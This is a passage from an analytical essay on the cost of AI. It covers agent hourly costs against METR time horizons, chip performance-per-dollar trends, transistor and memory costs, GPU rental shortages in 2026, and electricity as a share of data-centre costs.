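METR usually lets a model run until its performance stops improving, and often well past that point, so its total spending can't be used as the cost. Ord instead used a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with the spending allowed per task. On each curve, Ord marked the "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and the "saturation point", where the curve has nearly flattened and another 10% of spending adds only 1% to the horizon.

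At their sweet spots, models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. Near the top of their curves, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Its cost per task therefore rose from about $10 to $240, or roughly 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long.

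Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects practical use of agents to fall further and further behind the METR trend. Ord acknowledges gaps in the evidence. The chart covers few models, and Ord neither plotted hourly cost against release date nor fitted a trend. METR had also estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer reasoning models from those of o1, an expensive model. These newer models have the highest hourly costs in the comparison, so an error in their estimated costs could produce much of the apparent rise.

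A more direct way to compare AI and human costs is to multiply the tokens used in each of METR's recorded runs by the model's price, then divide by what a person would cost for the same task. For tasks that a model completed and that were close in length to its time horizon, the median ratio is about 3%, with no upward trend from one frontier model to the next.

The two results differ so much because Ord divides a budget by a horizon that depends on other, longer tasks. For example, an agent might complete one-hour tasks for $1 each. Raising its spending limit from $2 to $20 might let it also complete some eight-hour tasks at $20 each, which would raise its estimated horizon from, say, 1.5 to 2 hours. Ord's method divides the $20 limit by two hours and gives $10 an hour, although the agent spent $1 an hour on the short tasks and $2.50 an hour on the long ones. The limit has to cover the most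 expensive task that affects the horizon, but most tasks cost less than that.

GPT-5 shows the same effect. It completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but its horizon reached that range only when the spending limit exceeded $10 per task. As the limit rose past $10, most of the further growth in its horizon came from successes on tasks of four to sixteen hours. Across models, dividing the required budget by the horizon gives an hourly cost 9 to 64 times the median for successful runs near the horizon. An error that varies this much between models could also create a false trend.

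The 3% figure has the opposite bias, because it counts only successes. Among tasks of equal length, models probably succeed more often on those that need fewer steps, so the figure covers the cheaper tasks. It also leaves out the cost of failed attempts. At a success rate of 50%, a buyer pays for an average of two attempts per finished task, which raises 3% to 6% if failures cost as much as successes. Including failed runs noticeably raises the ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are expensive, but changes it little for most other models. However, a failed run doesn't reveal what success would have cost. Checking for failures adds another cost. If a person needs ten minutes to check a task that takes an hour to do, each check costs 17% of the human price, several times as much as the model.

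Selection is a smaller problem for the trend than for the level, because it could hide rising costs only if newer models succeeded on an ever cheaper share of the tasks near their horizons. A second calculation from the same records finds the longest task that a model has at least an even chance of completing within a fixed share of the human cost. It is less exposed to selection bias because a failure counts against the model just as overspending does. Since 2024, this horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending is unlimited or limited to a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human cost. The strictest limits exclude some models, leaving fewer data points for the trend. The costs are also approximate, because METR recorded only total tokens for most runs and the calculation assumes an equal split between input and output.

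The available evidence suggests that the per-task records are the better guide to what companies would pay for work that agents can already do. However, Ord's curves show that reaching the last part of a model's horizon takes a much higher spending limit. Bills can also rise rapidly while the hourly cost stays constant. A horizon that doubles every 3.0 to 3.3 months grows 12x to 16x a year, so the cost of a task at the horizon grows as fast even if the agent always costs 3% as much as a person. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar rise on GPQA-Diamond, but there the extra money buys more correct answers to the same questions, while on METR's tasks it buys longer work.

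### How long a high first price lasts

In a related essay, Ord argued that dependence on inference would become a lasting expense. According to Ord, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what worked, helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs, which users pay for at every request. It also takes a lot of compute to improve a model this way. In OpenAI's chart for o1, 100x more inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100x more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At half the slope, matching the gain from 100x more inference would take 100 × 100, or 10,000x, more reinforcement learning.

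Epoch AI agrees that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, but doubts the 10,000x figure. OpenAI left the numbers off the chart's horizontal axis, the slopes are based on a few data points, and better training methods can change them. In one much smaller-scale experiment, one method improved scores more than twice as steeply as another. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that AIME and SWE-bench scores rose at little extra cost because reinforcement learning doesn't directly make inference more expensive. This seems to conflict with the finding that gains come largely with longer outputs, but both can be right if models also learned to reason more concisely.

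Epoch AI's main objection is that the high cost of a new capability is temporary. Every model in Ord's comparison was among the best when it came out, so the comparison can't show how cheap the same ability becomes later. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath comparison, the cost fell about 3x in eight months, or 5.2x a year, at the low end of the 5x to 10x that Epoch AI considers roughly typical. That comparison was between OpenAI's o4-mini at high reasoning effort and GPT-5.2, a stronger model, at low effort, which means it reasoned more briefly. Distillation, faster methods of generating text and cheaper chips can all reduce the cost further.

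Epoch AI cautions that below some number of parameters, a model is probably too small to be a good general agent, however well its developer trains it. It adds that heavily distilled models seem to fail more easily in unfamiliar situations and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so benchmark prices may fall faster than the price of useful work. Epoch AI also regards its earlier price study, which left out reasoning models, as weak evidence here.

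How long a buyer must wait for a new capability to become affordable depends on how far its first price is from an acceptable one:

**waiting time in years = ln(first price / acceptable price) / ln(annual factor)**

If a new capability is at first ten times too expensive, it takes 12 months to reach an acceptable price when prices fall 10x a year, and 17 months when they fall 5x. At the 1.7x a year that Zhu found for list prices, it takes more than four years. The wait stays constant only if each new capability starts out equally far from an acceptable price. If that gap tripled every year while prices fell 5x, the wait would lengthen by about eight months each year, and affordable capabilities would advance at roughly 60% of the speed of the best ones. Ord expects this kind of widening delay. But if agents keep completing tasks near their horizons at a few per cent of the human cost, those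 tasks involve no such wait unless checking and failures use up the difference.

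## How much computing a dollar of chips buys

Cheaper chips explain only a modest part of the fall in AI prices. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 1.3 to 1.43 a year. But chips set the cost of every operation in training and inference, so a hardware slowdown would affect every model at once.

Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of them.

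### What buyers got from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI combined estimates of quarterly sales with the prices and specifications of 24 chips. For each quarter it calculated

**performance per dollar = combined performance of all chips sold / total spending on them**

A chip's performance here is its peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores the same as one that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations.

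In constant 2025 dollars, a dollar spent on chips bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. An exponential trend fitted to all 12 quarters shows growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Growth between the first and last quarters was lower, at 2.5-fold over 2.75 years or 40% a year, because the first quarter was about 29% above the fitted line. Nearly a third of the spending in that quarter went to chips, including Google's, that offered more computing per dollar than Nvidia's A100 and H100.

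Performance per dollar grew unevenly, so neither rate describes its path well. It rose by 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Blackwell's share of spending went from 20% in late 2024 to 79% a year later. In the final quarter of 2025, average performance per dollar improved by only about 2%. The three years of data therefore contain only one change of generation. If the series had stopped at the end of 2024, the growth rate between its endpoints would have been 21% a year.

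### Why older series are lower

Gundlach and colleagues took their 30% estimate from Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*. It covers leading Nvidia hardware and, as Epoch AI explains, uses one-eighth of the price of an eight-GPU server. The new series excludes servers, includes other designers and weights each chip by its sales.

Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) now lists growth in computing per dollar at 49% a year, up from 37%. This revision is poor evidence of an acceleration because the new figure covers only the years since 2023. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still gives a doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year, and describes Blackwell as a continuation of that pattern. The growth rate depends as much on the choice of chips as on the period. In 2022, Epoch AI found that computing per dollar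 doubled every 2.95 years for top GPUs (26% a year) and every 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning (40% a year).

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fitted trends to 102 Nvidia chips released from 2007 to 2025. It used launch prices without adjusting for inflation, so the gains in constant dollars would be somewhat larger.

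| Source | What a dollar buys | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Bit-operations, all chips sold, 2023 to 2025 | 49% |
| Epoch AI | Computing, successive generations since the early 2010s | 32% |
| Rahman | Computing, leading Nvidia GPUs with their servers | 30% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 16-bit operations, Nvidia GPUs, 2007 to 2025 | 41% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 32-bit operations, same chips | 31% |
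| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Memory bandwidth, same chips | 8% |

At 49% a year, the computing a dollar of chips buys grows 54x in ten years, almost four times as much as at 30% a year. A forecaster who extends the higher rate assumes that changes like the one to Blackwell will keep coming about as often and add as much computing per dollar.

### Where the gains came from

Chips have become much more expensive, but their performance has grown faster than their prices. In 2025 dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did at launch in 2016. By Epoch AI's measure, it delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times as much per dollar.

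Shrinking transistors is the oldest way to get more computing per dollar, because it lets designers fit more arithmetic units onto the same area of silicon. Epoch AI estimates that raw operations per second grow by around 20% a year, with specialised units and shorter number formats adding to that.

The specialised units are matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores and introduced in 2017. An ordinary core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. The first tensor cores did 64 of each, multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers and adding a third. Most of the computing in language models is this kind of work. Together with the 16-bit support that Nvidia had added in 2016, tensor cores raised 16-bit speed by roughly an order of magnitude, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. A tenfold increase over 18 years is equivalent to about 14% a year. Without it, the 41% in the table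 would be closer to 24%.

Lower precision also helps, since halving the bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes a chip about four times as fast, but a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. Even if models could work with single bits, going from 4 bits to 1 would only make chips another four times as fast.

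Counting bit-operations is meant to remove the gain from using lower-precision numbers. In plain operations, with the P100 at 16 bits and the GB300 at 4, the improvement per dollar would be about 150x instead of 37x. But the growth rate of 49% a year probably still includes some of the precision gain. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300, the GPU inside the GB300, at 4,500 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, which works out to over 50% more bit-operations at 4 bits than at 8. Epoch AI's figure for the GB300 appears to use the 4-bit speed. Recalculating the series with the 8-bit speed lowers the growth rate to roughly 40% a year, which is the relevant rate for developers whose models don't tolerate 4-bit numbers.

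Nvidia also got a one-time gain in AI performance by reassigning silicon from the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need. Its top GPUs have become slower at this arithmetic since 2022, and AMD's best 2025 GPU is 63 times as fast at it as Nvidia's.

A single piece of silicon, or die, can't be larger than the area that the manufacturing equipment exposes in one step, so each Blackwell GPU joins two dies in one package. This raises the GPU's performance much more than its performance per dollar, because two dies cost about twice as much as one.

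### The cost of a transistor

For decades, each generation of chip manufacturing made transistors smaller and cheaper. The fall in cost seems to have ended around the 28 nm generation, which entered mass production in about 2012. Generation names once referred to a physical length but no longer match one closely. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Zvi Or-Bach, who runs a chip-integration company, found in 2014 that the decline had stopped at 28 nm. Google's Milind Shah later reported at an industry conference that the cost of 100 million transistors had been flat or rising since 28 nm. The industry had been used to a 30% cut with each generation.

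The cost of making a transistor may now be rising. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 to make in TSMC's 5 nm generation and will cost about $11 at A16, three generations later. New capacity costs nearly twice as much to build, and a redesigned transistor and power supply make much of the old equipment unusable. The model is proprietary, and Bajarin gives a range for A16 from the high single digits to the low teens of dollars, with more confidence that the cost will rise than in how high it will go.

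Wafer prices are further evidence of this. Epoch AI assumes $17,000 for a wafer of the type Blackwell uses, and press reports have put a 2 nm wafer near $30,000. At those prices, a manufacturer would need to fit about 76% more working transistors onto each wafer to keep the cost per transistor constant.

Performance per dollar could still rise after 2012 because designers got more operations out of each transistor, and because transistors make up little of an AI chip's price. A wafer holds about 64 dies of the size Blackwell uses. If 60% of them work, each good one costs around $440, and a B200 GPU needs two. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the rest:

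| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 |
| Losses from failed packages | about $1,000 |
| Logic dies | $900 |
| Whole module, including other parts | about $6,400 |
| Reported selling price | $30,000 to $40,000 |

Doubling the cost of a transistor would add $900 to the cost of a B200, or about 3% of its selling price. If a successor had four times as many transistors, each at double the cost, its logic would cost $7,200, which is more than the entire B200 costs to make. Nvidia could absorb one such increase out of its margin, but not several in a row.

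Bajarin argues that AI buyers will continue to pay for hardware because they now judge it by the tokens or revenue it produces. That explains why manufacturers keep building new generations, but it doesn't make computing cheaper. A customer who pays more for each transistor needs correspondingly more work from it.

### Peak speed and useful work

All the computing rates above come from specification sheets, which give the speed a chip reaches when its arithmetic units are never idle. In practice, the units often wait for data from memory, because a chip must read every active parameter of a model to generate a token. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each and the chip reads 8 trillion bytes a second. The chip can read the whole model 114 times a second, so a single user gets at most 114 tokens a second. By the 2N rule, generating 114 tokens a second takes 16 trillion operations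 a second, less than 0.4% of the B300's 8-bit peak.

Providers avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once, so each reading of the parameters serves every user. In this example they would need about 280 simultaneous users to keep the arithmetic units busy, and each user's conversation also takes up memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed grew 32.5% a year faster than memory bandwidth, while bandwidth per dollar rose only 8% a year. Where memory is the bottleneck, buyers gain less than the trend in peak operations per dollar suggests.

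Yet recent measurements show larger gains than the specifications imply. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* found that the B300 delivered 12x the H100's performance per dollar on long agent tasks. Epoch AI's peak figures for the GB300 and the H100 differ by only 2.3x, or 4.7x after adjusting for the B300's use of 4-bit numbers and the H100's use of 8-bit ones. Memory capacity probably accounts for part of the remaining difference. The model's parameters fit on one B300 at 4 bits, with memory left over, but would fill five H100s at 8 bits.

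SemiAnalysis cautions that the test changes the number format along with the hardware, and that older chips can remain competitive when they serve few users. A broader comparison also favours the newer hardware. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6x. Peak speed has thus been an unreliable guide, sometimes overstating progress and sometimes understating it. The memory trend is still more worrying for a long extrapolation, because fitting a large model onto a single chip brings a large saving only once, and further progress depends on cheaper memory.

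### When transistors stop shrinking

In *Predicting GPU Performance* (Epoch AI, 2022), Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimated when GPU performance would reach its physical limit, using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Transistor size and the number of cores, the units that do the arithmetic, explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of speed. In their fit, doubling the number of cores multiplied speed by 1.9, and halving the transistor size multiplied it by 1.3.

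They then extended both trends until each met a limit. Transistors can't shrink much below 0.7 nm, close to the size of a silicon atom, and most of their estimates for the practical limit lie between 0.7 and 3 nm. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can add cores only by building each from fewer transistors, which eventually makes the cores worse. The median dates for reaching the two limits were 2030 and 2033. They predicted that progress would end between 2027 and 2035, with chips performing 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second.

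Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also converted this into 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, but those numbers leave out the price of the GPU. A chip that does 10¹⁴ operations a second does about 10²² in three years. If it costs $10,000, that is about 10¹⁸ operations per dollar.

It is too early to judge the forecast's dates. The average trend in the forecast's data implies a transistor generation of roughly 4 nm for 2026, and Blackwell's manufacturing process is of that class, so transistors have shrunk roughly on schedule. The predicted ceiling on speed matters less for AI than it seems to, because the forecast covers ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out tensor cores and three-dimensional designs. With tensor cores and 4-bit numbers, the B300 already does 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, 14 times the forecast's upper limit. But a good part of that lead comes from lower precision and specialisation,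 where much of the easy gain has already been made.

The forecast also assumes that transistors will keep shrinking at the old pace until they reach physical limits. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu acknowledge that research spending can't keep rising exponentially. If Bajarin is right about costs, those costs could slow the shrinking before physical limits do. Energy efficiency has more room to improve. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the possible gain at 50 to 1,000 times.

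### Chiplets, custom chips and lower margins

Hardware could keep getting cheaper for buyers even if transistors don't. Manufacturers can, for example, split a design into chiplets, smaller dies that they make separately and join in one package. Small dies are less likely to contain a defect, and only the parts that benefit need the newest and most expensive process. Tom's Hardware cites AMD's server processors as a success. But chiplets tend to use more power, and the packaging is expensive and scarce. In the B200, packaging and failed packages together cost more than twice as much as the logic dies.

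Google's custom chips offer more performance per dollar than Nvidia's, but most of that advantage seems to come from avoiding Nvidia's markup. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. The TPU's price is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's includes Nvidia's profit. If Nvidia's previous chip, the GB200, sold for the B200's estimated production cost, it would offer clearly more performance per dollar than the TPU. Google benefits from avoiding the markup, but outside customers do only if Google passes the savings on.

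Nvidia's markup is the largest potential source of further gains in performance per dollar. At $35,000, a B200 sells for 5.5 times what it costs to make, although Nvidia's realised margins on complete systems are likely lower. If competition cut the gross margin on the chip from about 80% to 50%, the price would fall to $12,800 and performance per dollar would rise 2.7x, equal to almost four years of progress at 30% a year. This gain could happen only once, and rivals have not yet forced Nvidia to cut its margin that far. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that AMD's best GPU overtook Nvidia's in 16-bit speed in 2025, by 12%, but they judge that this and other gains are too small to offset Nvidia's lead in software.

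The cost of an operation would also fall proportionally less than the chip's price, because servers, networks and buildings add substantially to the total, as Epoch AI notes. If chips made up half the cost of a data centre, a 2.7x cut in their price would reduce the total by about a third.

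## Shortages of chips and memory

New AI chips do more work per dollar of purchase price, but an hour on an Nvidia chip, old or new, cost more to rent in November 2026 than in January. Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell over the same period. Many AI companies rent their computing by the hour from giants such as Amazon or from neoclouds, smaller firms that specialise in AI chips. The number of chips is fixed in the short run, so if customers want more hours than the chips can supply, the rent rises until some customers give up, regardless of what an hour costs to provide.

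The gap between what a GPU costs and what it rents for can be large. In mid-2026 a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 systems cost about $5 million, or $70,000 per system, according to figures from The Information cited in 潘's *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏*. Spread over four years of continuous use, $70,000 comes to $2.00 an hour. The B300, the GPU inside the GB300, rented for $7.59 an hour in November. The other $5.59 has to cover buildings, power, staff, interest and idle hours. Whatever remains of it is profit, which is the part that grows in a shortage.

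How far rents can rise depends on what the computing is worth to the customer. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* estimates that AI tools return five to ten times their cost, which would leave room for much higher rents. That estimate relies on the firm's own experience with coding tools. Customers with thinner margins will stop renting sooner, and an investor in one GPU cloud told The Information that its core customers' businesses stop working above a certain price.

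### From logic die to server

TSMC makes the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the logic dies and feed them data. About eight weeks before shipment, TSMC joins the logic dies and HBM on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a form of advanced packaging called CoWoS. Server makers then add ordinary memory, storage, networking and cooling. Each chip needs all of these parts, so the scarcest one limits output.

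In March 2026 Epoch AI found that packaging and HBM, not logic dies, had limited the output of AI chips in 2025. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. When they needed more logic dies, they could outbid the makers of phones and PCs. There were few other buyers of packaging and HBM to outbid, so more output required new capacity.

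Epoch AI inferred the number of chips from company revenues and then estimated the parts that went into them. Even large errors in those estimates wouldn't close the gap between 12% and 90%. A high share doesn't prove a shortage, because AI companies would buy most of a product made almost exclusively for AI even if it were plentiful. Better evidence of a shortage is that all three HBM makers are effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

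The scarcest part has changed over time. Packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. It eased as TSMC raised its packaging capacity nearly fivefold, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. HBM then ran short, partly because newer chips carry much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 on the H200. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about two thirds of the increase. Epoch AI reports that the HBM shortage is likely to last through 2027. It also expects advanced logic to become scarcer as Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to TSMC's 3 nm process.

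Server makers made the shortage worse in early 2026 by raising their prices. SemiAnalysis reports that the increases were much larger than rising memory costs justified. Some cloud operators then delayed or abandoned projects, which kept new capacity off the rental market just as demand was accelerating.

### Memory prices

The shortage extends beyond HBM to conventional DRAM, the working memory of servers, PCs and phones. The same three companies also make most of it. According to *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026), by the market-research firm TrendForce, cloud companies began ordering far more conventional DRAM in late 2025 as they added general-purpose servers alongside their AI servers. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for DDR5, the standard type for servers, were heading for about five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026.

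Much of that rise came in one quarter. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) forecast that conventional DRAM would cost 90–95% more in the first quarter than in the last quarter of 2025. Together, the two estimates imply that DDR5 prices had already risen about 2.6x during 2025. TrendForce forecast a further rise of 58–63% for the second quarter of 2026, and the two quarterly increases together would triple prices in half a year.

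Sales figures support a rise of that size. Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), citing TrendForce data, puts the DRAM industry's third-quarter revenue at $192.6 billion. That is 3.6 times the revenue of the last quarter of 2025, and production can't have grown nearly so fast. TrendForce expects a smaller price rise of 10–15% in the fourth quarter. This slowdown doesn't mean that supply has caught up, because nearly half of all purchases now fall under long-term agreements that cap the price, and PC and phone makers are struggling to pay more.

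Memory is absorbing much of the money that cloud companies spend on AI. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, and that their total capital spending will grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. On those numbers, spending on everything else would fall by about 9% in 2027, so the growth in capital spending would greatly overstate the growth in computing.

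More expensive memory also raises the cost of making the chips. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a 2027 price range of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4, the next generation of memory. At those prices, the amount of memory in a B300 would cost between $6,900 and $12,700. Epoch AI estimated that the memory in a B200, which has about a third less, cost $2,900.

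### What an hour on a chip costs

Digital Citizen gives approximate rents for January 2026. Later figures come from Ornn, a trading platform for computing, and Silicon Data, a data company. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports Ornn's September prices, and the page for Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* also lists the company's chip rents for about 21 November. Nebius, a large neocloud, publishes its own rates, which TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%* lists by chip.

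| Nvidia chip | January | Ornn, 7 Sept | Silicon Data, Nov | Nebius on demand, before and from 1 Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | | | $1.64 | |
| H100 | just under $2 | $3.28 | $3.10 | $3.85, then $4.50 |
| H200 | | $4.56 | | $4.50, then $5.40 |
| B200 | just under $5 | $6.75 | $6.94 | $7.15, then $8.50 |
| B300 | | | $7.59 | $7.85, then $9.50 |

The H100's rental price rose by more than half from January to November, and the B200's rose by about 40%, if the January figures are comparable with Silicon Data's.

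Nebius had already raised its on-demand rates by about 30% on 1 June, so with the October increase, an hour on a B300 costs roughly 57% more than it did in May. KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*, a Reuters report, says the rival neocloud CoreWeave was also signing contracts at higher prices. Amazon raised the price of reserved blocks of GPU time by about 20% in July.

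Old chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, but companies that can't get Blackwell chips will rent almost any chip that can run their models. Digital Citizen lists rent for the A100, a 2020 chip two generations older than Blackwell, as rising since January, but doesn't give a starting figure. Silicon Data's chief executive told The Information in July that rents for older Nvidia chips had risen more than 20% in a year. According to SemiAnalysis, some customers renewed H100 contracts in early 2026 at the same rates they had agreed to two or three years before.

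### Why the rental figures disagree

Ornn's price for a B200 nearly tripled in six months, from $2.31 in early March (reported by Tunguz) to $6.75 in September. Silicon Data recorded a rise of only about 20% between January and July. The two prices were close by the autumn, so most of the disagreement is about the starting price. Tunguz describes Ornn's figures as spot prices, which providers charge for spare capacity at short notice. Spot prices fall furthest when chips stand idle and rise most when they run out, so a growth rate measured from a low in the spot market exaggerates the increase that most customers faced.

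Most spending on GPU rental is under private contracts of six months or more. SemiAnalysis, which surveys over 100 buyers and sellers about these contracts, found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Providers keep posted on-demand rates fixed for months and then change them in one step, often after contract prices have already moved.

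The level also depends on the type of price. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour for an H100, and Nebius was charging $4.50. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put a B200 at $9.52 in late November, over a third above Silicon Data's figure from a week before. Eastmoney's *Nebius第三季度GPU小时价格平均上涨逾20% 短期集群价格超过预留价格两倍* (2026) reports that Nebius told shareholders short-term clusters were selling for more than twice its reserved price. Joining a January contract price to a November spot price could therefore produce almost any trend. Contract prices are the better guide to the cost of running AI on a large scale.

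### What is left for the buyer

Suppose an old chip rents for $2 an hour and does one unit of work an hour. A new chip does four units an hour and, in a balanced market, rents for $4. Each unit then costs $1 instead of $2, so performance per dollar has doubled. If a shortage then raises all rents by 40%, about as much as the B200's rent rose in 2026, the new chip costs $5.60 an hour and each unit of work costs $1.40.

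**buyer's gain = gain in performance per dollar / (1 + rise in rents) = 2 / 1.4 = 1.43x**

A buyer who upgrades gets less than half of the expected improvement. A buyer who keeps the old chip pays $2.80 per unit and gets 29% less work per dollar than before. If rents doubled, even the buyer who upgrades would gain nothing.

Rents in November were close to that last case for some users. A B300 cost 2.4 times as much per hour as an H100 and does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations at peak speed. A customer whose model needed 8-bit numbers and fit comfortably on an H100 got no more arithmetic per dollar by upgrading.

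### A pause or an end

A 40% rise in rents cancels a little over a year of hardware progress at 32% a year, Epoch AI's long-run rate for successive chip generations. If rents permanently stayed 40% above their normal level relative to cost, price-performance would improve about 11.5x over ten years instead of 16x, or 28% a year. The trend would stop altogether only if rents rose 32% a year relative to cost, reaching four times their normal level after five years. Rents that high would make new capacity very profitable, so a permanent halt requires something that prevents suppliers from building it.

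Several things limit how quickly supply can grow over the next few years. A new chip plant generally takes two years or more to build and equip, and then needs time to reach full output. Memory makers also have reason to be cautious. DRAM prices collapsed in 2019 and again in 2022–23, when the makers lost billions of dollars and cut investment. A plant built to meet 2026 demand may open during the next glut. TrendForce forecasts that DRAM prices will keep rising in 2027, by 5–10% in the first quarter and by 0–5% in each of the third and fourth quarters. Tunguz (2026) cites a Bank of America projection that demand for AI computing will exceed supply through 2029.

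Past shortages nevertheless ended, some abruptly. According to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, H100 rental prices started at about $4.70 an hour in 2023 and rose above $8. They later fell to about $2, and dropped again in the spring and summer of 2025, according to a16z's *Charts of the Week*. Even after the increases of 2026, an H100 rents for less than half its earlier peak. TSMC's expansion of packaging capacity shows that suppliers can relieve a constraint within about two years when they commit to it.

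Customers are also taking on some of the risk that makes memory companies hesitate. Large buyers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the machines in them. In packaging, Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) describes Intel's attempt to offer an alternative to CoWoS. US export controls have so far eased the HBM shortage for American designers by closing the Chinese market, to which Samsung had shipped an estimated 7 million stacks in December 2024 alone.

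The historical record suggests that the shortage is more likely to cause a long interruption to the trend than to end it. Forecasts that run to 2027 or 2028 shouldn't assume that rents will fall as fast as chips improve. Over ten years the shortage matters less, unless a new constraint appears each time suppliers clear the last one. That is a real possibility with advanced logic. AI chip designers can outbid phone makers while they use only 12% of the supply, but they will have less room to do so as their share grows.

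## Energy as a cost and as a limit

Pessimists about AI claim that electricity will make each operation expensive. They also claim that utilities can't connect enough new power for AI computing to keep growing at its present speed. The evidence for the first claim is weak, but the second is more serious, at least until about 2030.

### The electricity bill for one chip

Nvidia's H100 draws 700 watts at full load, and Epoch AI estimates that servers, networking and cooling bring the total to about 1,700 watts per chip. Running one chip at that power all year uses about 14,900 kilowatt-hours (kWh). At 8.34 cents per kWh, Epoch AI's figure for the average industrial price in the US states where companies are building data centres, the electricity costs about $1,240 a year. The chip itself cost about $30,000 in 2023, or $6,000 a year over five years.

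| Cost per year | Power at 8.34 cents | Power at double the price |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Electricity | $1,240 | $2,480 |
| Total | $7,240 | $8,480 |

Doubling the price of power raises the total by 17%. This overstates the effect, because the table includes the power used by servers and cooling but not the cost of buying them. In Epoch AI's model, a whole data centre with 1 gigawatt (GW) of Nvidia GB200 systems costs $8.5 billion a year. If the equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average and cooling and other overheads add 14% to its power use, as the model assumes, electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total. Doubling its price would therefore add 7%, much less than the 40% rise in B200 rents during 2026.

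Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, and that an independent market monitor blamed data centres for up to a quarter of the increase. A 76% rise in a data centre's whole electricity bill would raise its total costs by about 5%.

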